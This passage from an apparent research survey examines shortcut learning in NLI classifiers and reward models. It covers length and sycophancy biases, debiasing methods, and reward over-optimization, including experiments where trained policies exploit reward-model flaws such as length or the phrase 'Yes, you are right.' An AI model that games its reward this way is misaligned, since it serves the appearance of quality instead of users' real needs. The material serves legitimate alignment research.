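OLMo 3 32B labeled 89.3% of MultiNLI correctly. With all nouns removed from the text, it kept 70% of its lead over chance, for an accuracy of about 72.5%. On Adversarial NLI, it kept only 19% of its lead. The 7B version kept 68% on MultiNLI, so size made little difference there.

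The models might have memorized MultiNLI during pretraining. To rule this out, the researchers built new examples from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either following MultiNLI's instructions or avoiding known cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. The table shows each model's accuracy on the complete cue-free examples and the share of the lead it retained after deletions, both in percent.

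| Model | Cue-free, complete text | No nouns: MultiNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
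| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With the nouns deleted, which leaves words such as "not" and "never" in place, all seven models tested did better on the MultiNLI-style examples than on the other style. With only nouns and verbs kept, which removes those words, all seven did worse on the MultiNLI-style examples. Memorization can't explain this, because none of the models had seen the examples. The exact figures are uncertain because the two styles also differ in other ways, such as length, and most examples had only one annotator.

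The models labeled 93% to 98% of the complete cue-free examples correctly, so they did not need the cues. They seem to use the cues when the text no longer supports a proper inference. This is a less serious fault than BERT's on HANS, where the model followed the rule even though the full text was available.

Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was a partial exception. It retained similar shares on MultiNLI (43%) and Adversarial NLI (38%), although the test used only 400 examples from each. On the new examples, however, it showed the same preference for cues as the other models.

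Prompting has also made other biases more important. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists the position of information and the style of the text alongside negation and overlap. Some models also tend to give one answer when the input is unclear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI examples when the nouns were removed, up from 52% with the complete text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had to correct for this before they could measure how well the model could still do the task.

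### Larger reward models

Larger backbones also make better reward models on average, but not in every category. *RewardBench 2* tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response out of four, so chance accuracy is 25% in most categories. The table compares backbones with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on the same combination of two preference datasets. Tulu 3 is an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1.

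| Category | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Tulu 3 8B | Tulu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 | 81.3 | 73.3 | 80.8 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 36.9 |
| Math | 61.7 | 69.9 | 57.9 | 67.8 |
| Safety | 89.6 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
| Focus | 90.7 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| Ties | 76.4 | 88.3 | 60.6 | 83.1 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.1 | 68.2 | 72.2 |

The larger models were better at spotting factual and mathematical errors and at treating equally correct answers alike (the Ties category). They were worse on Focus, where the wrong responses answer a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. A reward model that gives too little weight to the prompt would fail on these examples. The researchers tried fewer training settings for the larger models, which may explain some of the drop.

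Training data affected Focus scores more than model size did. A reward model built on Tulu 3 8B scored 71.3% when trained on one of the two datasets and 93.7% when trained on the other. The benchmark doesn't control for length or formatting, so its scores can't show whether larger reward models rely less on either.

Reward models slightly prefer text from the language model they were built on, and a stronger backbone would not obviously remove this preference. *RewardBench 2* measured it by having reward models with different backbones rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Because the reward models all ranked the same responses, their rankings were comparable even though the responses differed in quality. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of Qwen and Tulu.

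### Two reward models from one backbone

How a reward model uses its backbone matters as well. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model that can share a backbone, training data and loss. An explicit reward model multiplies the backbone's final representation of the prompt and response, h(x, y), by a learned list of weights u:

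r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

An implicit reward model uses the reward from DPO, where π is the language model's current probability for the response and π₀ is its probability before training:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The researchers worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response. For an explicit model whose representations stay fixed, the change is proportional to

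h(new response) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

The new response gains if its representation resembles the chosen response's more than the rejected one's. Its exact words don't matter, so a paraphrase with a similar representation gains too.

For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on whether the same tokens appear. Raising the probability of "Yes" at the start of an answer can lower the probability of "Certainly", which would fit equally well. Training on one good response can therefore lower the reward of another that means the same thing.

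Razin and colleagues trained small explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

They then trained both kinds on real preference data, using six backbones with one to eight billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

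| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Math from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

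Explicit models did better than implicit models when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. The theory doesn't explain why implicit models did better when trained on chat and tested on math and code. Explicit models still lost almost 9 points on paraphrased and translated responses, though some of that loss may come from small backbones being weaker in French and Spanish.

The formula for explicit models also shows why good representations don't prevent shortcuts. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for accuracy and one for length, and the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one on accuracy and 3 higher on length. Training on this pair raises the reward of other responses three times as much per unit of length as per unit of accuracy. Only pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other is longer can correct this.

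Several experiments on preference data, including Moya and colleagues' tests with invented hotels, used DPO, so they measured implicit rewards. Explicit reward models may depend less on particular words than those results suggest, but they can still learn to reward length or formatting, since a strong pretrained model also represents those features.

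## When is a correlated feature a bias at all?

Most of the methods described so far weaken the link between some feature and the label. Whether this corrects a bias or discards information depends on how much the feature ought to count, which can't be determined from correlations in the data. Researchers argued about this for NLI and similar tasks in 2021 and 2022. The question is harder for preference data, because the label records what someone liked.

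### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if all labels are equally likely given any one word:

p(label | word) = 1 / number of labels

Gardner and colleagues give the example of "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews with this word are positive, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They accept that a developer who only wants to classify reviews accurately should use the word. Their standard applies to data meant to test or teach understanding.

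They then show how small habits break the standard. Imagine a writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source, but rejects a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. Of every 100 examples with the word, the writer keeps all 50 positive ones and 50(1 − r) negative ones. The positive share is

50 / [50 + 50(1 − r)] = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is 52.6% when r = 0.1 and 67% when r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back to 50%. When r = 0.1, the share is about 0.5 standard errors above 50% if 100 examples contain the word, and 5.3 if 10,000 do.

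By this test, SNLI has many more artifacts than earlier lists included. Even "for" and "to" are associated with neutral, and "there" and "near" with entailment. When a model trained on SNLI was given one-word inputs, the 50 words most strongly associated with each label raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 least associated with it. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

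Hiring more annotators cancels out individual habits but not shared ones, such as those that come from the instructions. Likewise, if most annotators prefer long answers, hiring more of them would not average out that preference.

The theory also implies that an edit to an example should change its label about half the time. Edits to questions in BoolQ came close to this and removed nearly all the single-word correlations. Edits to movie reviews always reversed the label and left the correlations about as strong as before.

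### Too little balance and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) reply in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words is not enough. In their toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorize the two-word phrases, and may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

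Balancing the phrases as well would make "not good" positive half the time, and the model could no longer learn what "not" does. If developers balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest document, each document would appear equally often with every label, and there would be nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful point exists between the two extremes. Serrano and colleagues' attempt to balance SNLI, which made two-word phrases less balanced, suggests that such a point would be hard to find.

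Their second argument is that complete balance is undesirable even if possible. Writers leave most of the context unstated, so readers rely on default assumptions. They assume that a person who receives a gift is happy, and that "the president of the U.S." means the current one unless the text is about 2019 or a television series. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model trained on data balanced against them would have none to use.

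Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations, but they recommend putting more effort into three alternatives:

- Train on more text with negation, sarcasm, humor and metaphor, so that models learn when a default fails.
- Let models abstain or ask for more information. A RoBERTa model labeled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant.
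- Use few or no training examples for the task, so that models see fewer artifacts.

The third has largely happened for NLI, which language models now usually do from a prompt, but reward models still learn from large labeled datasets. The second applies to preference data too, since an annotator who has no opinion but must pick a winner may pick the longer answer.

### Irrelevant and necessary features

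In a film review, replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name doesn't change the sentiment. The word "not" is different. If the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, and nobody can tell this without the "not". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, call the name irrelevant and the negation necessary. They define the difference with two probabilities:

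- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature changed.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature.

The director's name is low on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" is high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because adding it to a sentence doesn't always create a contradiction. A model should ignore the name, but it should use "not" together with the other words.

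The researchers compared an irrelevant feature with a necessary one on MultiNLI, using RoBERTa-large. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to hypotheses so that it usually marked a neutral pair. The necessary feature was word overlap. They balanced the labels so that neither feature predicted them, then trained the model on one group of examples and tested it on another. Whether the training examples had "!!" made little difference. But a model trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailed ones, which often require world knowledge (for example, that northern Canada is cold). Erasing word overlap from the model's representations also sharply reduced accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, while erasing "!!" did little harm.

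This helps explain why Mendelson and Belinkov found word overlap easier to extract from debiased models. Joshi and colleagues measured a compression of 3.5 for overlap after ordinary training and 4.2 after product of experts. Balancing the data cut compression for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2, but product of experts cut it only to 42.9.

Necessary features also complicate testing. RoBERTa-large labeled 93.6% of the non-entailed, high-overlap pairs in MultiNLI correctly, but only 56.2% of those in HANS. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so a low score on HANS partly reflects unfamiliar grammar.

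Length in preference data is more like the word "not" in natural language inference data than like "!!", because it affects the quality of an answer but doesn't determine it. Cutting a good answer in half usually makes it worse, but padding a bad answer doesn't make it good.

### Invariance and the direction of cause

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what a model should do with a feature that ought not to matter. A model f is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature, along with whatever it affects in the text, would leave the output the same:

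f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Here X(z) is the text as it would be if the feature had the value z. For example, a sentiment score should not change when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food".

This differs from Gardner and colleagues' standard. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows the difference with restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review, although swapping the dish would not change the sentiment. If negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, "isn't" does not predict the label, although deleting it would reverse the meaning. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features like "pizza", which predict the label without affecting it. He argues that finding them takes knowledge of the subject, because nearly every word will correlate with the label to some degree.

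Developers rarely have two texts that differ in just one respect, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that developers can check on ordinary data. These conditions depend on whether the label or the text came first.

In MultiNLI, workers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Negation is more common in contradictions, so a correct model will predict contradiction more often when it sees a negation. Invariance requires only that predictions don't depend on negation among examples with the same label. When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, however, the text comes before the label. Suppose book reviews are more positive and book buyers also vote "helpful" more readily. An invariant model's predictions should then be unrelated to sentiment across all reviews, not just among those with the same label.

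Each condition gives a different training penalty. On MultiNLI, the within-label penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, and the overall penalty did not. On product reviews where the label came first, the overall penalty made BERT more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

Preference annotators judge finished text, so their data resemble the helpfulness votes. Synthetic pairs in which a language model writes a deliberately bad answer resemble MultiNLI. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tested both penalties on reward models. In one experiment, they inserted "Yes, you are right." into the chosen response 80% of the time and into the rejected response the rest of the time, so the label determined the text. After they trained policies, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase on 93% of test prompts with an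 ordinary reward model, 63% with the overall penalty and 20% with the within-label penalty. On human preference data that mentioned demographic groups, the overall penalty reduced discrimination more than the within-label penalty did. Both results fit the theory, but two datasets are not much support for it.

Invariance can also remove useful information. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. A model invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail, even if that detail is useful in every dataset.

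### The assumption behind length debiasing

Zhao and colleagues' method assumes that length should have no influence at all on a reward model's scores. It fits the model's length bias with a small network and penalizes any correlation with the fit. The network receives only the number of tokens in a response, encoded as 32 numbers. The reward model is first trained in the ordinary way, and then the network learns to produce an output that correlates as strongly as possible with the model's scores.

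The fitted curve was steep up to about 100 tokens and flatter after that. It would have this shape if very short answers tend to leave things out, so the network may partly have fitted real differences in content. The penalty treats correlation due to content the same way as correlation due to bias.

The table shows accuracy in percent on held-out pairs from a public human preference dataset.

| Reward model | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen | All pairs |
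|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, debiased | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 80.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, debiased | 69.1 | 66.4 | 67.3 |

Zhao and colleagues interpret the drop in the first column as the loss of a shortcut, and some evidence supports them. When the debiased Qwen model picked the best of eight answers, its choices averaged 543 characters, compared with 638 for the ordinary model. The correction also did more good than harm, at least as judged by GPT-4, which preferred the debiased model's choices to the starting model's answers 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary model's choices, with no adjustment for length.

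Even so, they question in their limitations section whether the correlation between length and preference should be zero. They point out that people often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for a long answer.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of length from that of information, using GPT-4 as the judge. An answer repeated three times lost to the original more often than it won, and so did an answer filled with broad, unrelated details. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. GPT-4 apparently favored long answers mostly because they contained more information.

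But favoring the more informative answer can mislead a judge too. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined models that judge answers about images. They were over 65% accurate when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs. When that share rose to 50%, they did only slightly better than chance.

### What a length-only model takes away

Suppose annotators choose the longer of two responses 80% of the time, so being longer raises the log-odds of being chosen by 1.39. Suppose also that 0.4 of this comes from useful detail and 0.99 from a preference for length itself. A bias-only model whose only input is length learns the full 1.39. If product-of-experts training uses this model's output as an offset, the reward model scores a typical longer response no higher than the shorter one, which gives it a 50% chance of being chosen. Removing only the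 preference for length would have left the longer response 0.4 ahead, with a 60% chance.

The reward model's input includes the full text, so it can still distinguish detail from padding. Suppose half of the longer responses contain extra detail worth 0.8 and the other half contain only padding. The debiased model can learn to score the detailed responses 0.8 higher than the padded ones, but it scores both about 0.4 too low relative to short responses. A detailed response then scores about 0.4 above a short one instead of 0.8, and a padded response scores about 0.4 below a short one instead of the same. A test that used only padded responses would make this reward model look well corrected.

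How much a length correction can change varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses in its data average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and that length alone could not distinguish them. Correcting for length there would remove little, whether useful signal or bias.

Three kinds of data could help separate the 0.4 from the 0.99:

- Pairs with the same content but different lengths, judged by people, would measure the liking for length itself.
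- Pairs of equal length but with different amounts of detail would measure the value of detail.
- Ordinary pairs with a count of the correct, relevant facts in each response would let developers estimate both effects together. They could then use only the length effect, 0.99, as the offset. But if readers value something that the count misses, such as a clear example, its effect would be attributed to length.

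The first kind is hard to make. Wang and colleagues note that it is very difficult to turn a response of length 100 into an otherwise identical one of length 50. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of rewriting each response twice. Bharadwaj and colleagues used it so that side effects, such as corrected typos, would largely cancel out. Reber and colleagues warn that the rewriting instruction determines what the comparison measures. Asking for the same content in more words tests padding, while asking for additional relevant information tests detail.

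Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of the tested feature, with an average correlation of −0.12 across length and four other features. This doesn't suggest that people like padding for its own sake, but an average over five features is weak evidence about length. Their sample rewrite for length adds clumsy phrases, such as "muscular fortification", but also facts, such as 30 minutes of exercise a day. Participants explained each choice in writing, and those comments could show whether they valued the extra material.

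### Who decides

Even a perfect measurement would not settle what to do with the 0.99. Gardner and colleagues decide by the purpose of the task. If the task is meant to test understanding, they hold that no single feature should predict the label, so there is no need to judge each feature separately. Schwartz and Stanovsky give more weight to context. By their reasoning, a chatbot that can't tell how much detail a user wants could ask. Veitch and colleagues leave the decision to the analyst, and Eisenstein also relies on knowledge of the subject. Joshi and colleagues' definitions depend on how the correct label would change after an edit, and finding that out often requires people to label the edited examples.

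Reward-model researchers disagree about whether annotators' judgments can be the standard for bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare reward models with the majority of three human judges, so by their measure a preference for lists is not a fault if most of the judges share it. *CoLD* (2025) corrects length bias in reward models that score individual steps of mathematical solutions. It treats the labels themselves as biased towards verbosity, and describes unbiased labels as practically impossible to obtain. A footnote in *Beyond Reward Hacking* defines the "true" causes of a preference as whatever the user believes them to be.

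The dispute matters less where someone can check the answer. An expert can overrule a crowd worker who calls a neutral pair a contradiction, and a mathematician can reject a long solution that contains a mistake. That makes it easier to justify treating length as spurious in mathematics, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does. Its reward model gave nearly the same average score to chosen solutions of every length.

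Demographic cues are another relatively clear case of bias. Schwartz and Stanovsky exempt social biases from their objection to balancing, because developers may want to stop models from using stereotypes as defaults. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) requires consistent responses when demographic information is irrelevant to the task. Standard reinforcement learning made its models more helpful but less consistent, partly because the reward model was sensitive to demographic cues in the prompt.

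No expert can tell an annotator that liking a longer answer is a mistake, but annotators may change their minds after checking whether the extra text is accurate or useful. If their preference for length disappears after this check, developers have a good reason to remove it from the reward model. If it remains, removing it means overruling the people whose preferences the model is supposed to predict.

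## What changes when a policy is trained against the reward model?

An NLI test set stays fixed, but training shifts a policy towards answers the reward model overrates. The reward model then makes the same mistake more often, and a small bias can affect most of the policy's answers.

### How far training magnifies a small bias

Developers usually train the policy π to maximize

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

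Here π_ref is the model that training starts from, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from it. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. The policy that maximizes this expression is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Training to this optimum multiplies the odds of producing one response over another by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) set β to 0.05, as did the training experiments in *RewardBench 2*. If a length correction leaves a bias of 0.1 points towards the longer of two equally good responses, then with β = 0.05 the odds of the longer one grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A policy that was equally likely to write either response before training now writes the longer one 88% of the time. On a preference pair, the same 0.1-point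 bias gives the longer response only a 52.5% predicted chance of being preferred, and it changes the ranking only when two responses are almost tied.

In practice, training stops well short of the optimum, and β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. A small β also magnifies real differences in quality as much as it magnifies bias. But a weaker penalty lets any bias in the scores affect the policy more. On a summarization task, Shen and colleagues found that the average summary length was 51 when β was 0.05 and 220 with no penalty. The longer summaries won only 42% of comparisons with the shorter ones.

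How much damage a bias does also depends on how far the policy can push the biased feature. Suppose a reward model's score is

quality + 0.2 × length

where quality and length are independent, normally distributed, and have a standard deviation of 1 in the test data. The model ranks a pair wrongly only when the difference in length outweighs an opposite difference in quality. This happens in a share arctan(0.2)/π of pairs, about 6%, so its accuracy is about 94%.

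If the policy varies length five times as widely, length contributes as much to differences in score as quality does, and accuracy falls to 75%, although the reward model is the same. Best-of-64 selection, which samples 64 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, then picks responses that are about 8.3 units longer and 1.7 units better than average. Without the length term in the reward model, they would be 2.3 units better than average.

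Quality still rises in this example because length does no harm. If each unit of length reduced a response's value to the reader by 0.2 units, the extra length would exactly cancel the gain in quality, leaving the selected responses no better than average. The same reward model would still rank 87% of pairs correctly on the original test data.

### Over-optimization

Training against a reward model often improves answers at first and then makes them worse, which researchers call over-optimization. Measuring this would take a very large number of human labels, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters instead of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized policies against the proxies and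 tracked the gold model's score.

The gold score R rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early gain and b the later loss. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted results up to n = 60,000.

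Larger proxies had smaller values of b, and more training data also helped. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They suggest two main causes. The first is noise in the proxy, which makes the gain smaller than the proxy predicts but, under simple assumptions, never reverses it, as with harmless length in the example above. The second is that the policy starts producing responses outside the range where the proxy was reliable. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns that longer is better without limit. They attribute most of the decline to the second cause, and report having seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

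Over-optimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

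More preference data raises the peak gold score only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest gold score it reached. These peaks rose nearly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The pattern also held when noise had changed a third of the labels, although log M fit about equally well for the smallest proxy. The experiments only tested selection among sampled responses and did not train any policies.

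### How much of the gain is length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic labels for dialogues (RLCD). They sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band, which shows how much of the gain did not come from writing more. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

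reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

The targets were 156, 250 and 120 tokens. The win rates in the table are against the starting model, with language models as judges.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training on the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
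| Win rate, reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone reproduced nearly all the improvement. The judges may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than the length formula did (141 tokens against 118) but a lower win rate. The formula also worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD without a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length by describing things more fully. If so, a reward for length can improve content indirectly.

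These reward models were weak by current standards. The one for WebGPT ranked only 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, so a better one might beat the length formula more clearly.

The team also tried to control length during PPO by strengthening the KL penalty, penalizing length or removing long samples. Policies still wrote more than the starting model, and their rewards were lower than with standard training. With the length penalty, training did not raise the reward on two of the three datasets. This suggests that most of the problem was in the reward models.

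### Policies trained on debiased reward models

Shen and colleagues trained a reward model with product of experts and then trained a policy on its scores. The main model had seven billion parameters and the bias-only model 560 million. They added random noise to the bias-only model's input to obscure the meaning, and expected a small model with a high learning rate to rely on length. But they did not give it length as a feature or restrict it to length, so it may also have learned some real signs of quality, which the main model would then have given less weight.

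With an ordinary reward model, the policy's average response length rose from 513 to 689 on one dataset and from 532 to 721 on another. These lengths are probably in characters, because the limit was 512 tokens. With the debiased reward model, the averages rose to only 586 and 617, so debiasing prevented 59% of the increase on the first dataset and 55% on the second. Human judges preferred the debiased policy to the ordinary one in 57.5% of comparisons on the first dataset, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 did so in 59.6%. The human judges saw only a small number of responses.

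The correlation between length and score in these policies' reward model was only 0.18 before debiasing and 0.15 afterwards. Even so, training on the reward model before debiasing lengthened responses by a third.

The information-theoretic method that Li and colleagues published in December 2025 also reduced the reward model's correlation with length only slightly, from 0.533 to 0.468. They used PPO to train two policies on 20,000 prompts, with their own reward model and several others. The table shows, in percent, average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and the first policy's AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4. InfoRM targets biases that nobody has named.

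| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 62.8 | 55.7 | – | – |
| Skywork, not debiased | 63.3 | 56.9 | 29.4 | 13.2 |
| Skywork with a length penalty | 61.4 | 56.5 | – | – |
| Product of experts | 63.1 | 57.9 | 26.6 | 11.4 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 55.3 | 25.2 | 11.0 |
| Li and colleagues | 66.2 | 59.3 | 31.3 | 19.7 |

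On ArenaHard, another benchmark, the first policy beat the baseline in 54.3% of comparisons, and its answers averaged 679 tokens to the baseline's 754. As with RRM, judges preferred the new policy's answers even though they were shorter. However, the ArenaHard judge was instructed to look for concise answers, which favors any method that shortens them.

The gain in benchmark accuracy is harder to interpret. Three benchmarks account for most of the first policy's lead over the one trained with Skywork. One is RACE, a reading test on which scores ranged from 53.9% to 78.9% depending on the reward model. The policies were trained briefly on general prompts, so differences that large may reflect how they format their answers more than how well they read. Product of experts had no consistent advantage over the ordinary reward model in these tests.

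The correction used for these policies was also mild. With a penalty ten times as strong, the reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons rose from 47.9% to 64.4%, while Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9% and Normal accuracy from 73.6% to 71.3%. Li and colleagues rejected this version because its accuracy on RewardBench dropped. They did not report training a policy on it, so whether it would have produced a better or worse policy is unknown.

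Neither study measured whether its trained policies had become more sycophantic or more heavily formatted. Li and colleagues did test reward models for sycophancy, using pairs in which the worse response began with "Yes, you are right." In one setting, accuracy was 82.6% with ordinary training, 88.6% with a correction for sycophancy alone, and 84.4% with a correction for length as well, so adding the second correction removed much of the benefit of the first. In another setting, with more of these phrases in the training data, adding it lowered accuracy by only about one point. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made a policy's answers more confident and less accurate, which is a reason to run such tests on the policy too.

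### Does benchmark accuracy predict a better policy?

*RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models on best-of-n selection by having each choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven benchmarks. The reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. All of the responses came from one fixed model, so the reward models could not influence the responses they judged.

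The same team got a different result when they used PPO to train 17 policies from Tulu 3 8B, each with a different reward model. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different model from the policy or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Other benchmarks had the same weakness. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model, using their own policy's model family and prompts, instead of using the finished reward model.

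A reward model's held-out accuracy can even fall while the policy trained on it improves. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the Stack data until longer and shorter responses won equally often. The new reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, partly because it could no longer rely on length. But the policy trained on it beat the ordinary one in 57% of comparisons, with answers of 148 tokens instead of 257. On RLCD, the same treatment left most of the length bias in place, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons. A drop in accuracy after debiasing is therefore weak evidence of whether the policy got better or worse.

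Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer another reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give almost identical scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write, so that training has little to work with. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

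(variance of the reward over the policy's own responses)^(−1/3)

If the variance is eight times smaller, this minimum time doubles. An accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores are more spread out. Razin and colleagues found this in experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

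This complicates comparisons between debiased and ordinary reward models. In the earlier example with widely varying length, removing the length term halves the variance of the scores. Unless developers rescale the rewards, a policy trained on the corrected scores for the same number of steps may change less in every respect. Its answers could be shorter partly because it has learned less. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model would help separate the effect of debiasing from the effect of learning less.

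### New labels on the policy's own responses

NLI researchers had to guess which sentences would expose a shortcut. Adversarial NLI improved on guessing by testing examples against existing models, but researchers still didn't know which sentences a classifier would meet in use. Reward-model builders can find out which responses their model will have to score by sampling from the policy. If the policy has found a flaw in the reward model, the sampled responses will exploit it, and people can label pairs of those responses and retrain the reward model.

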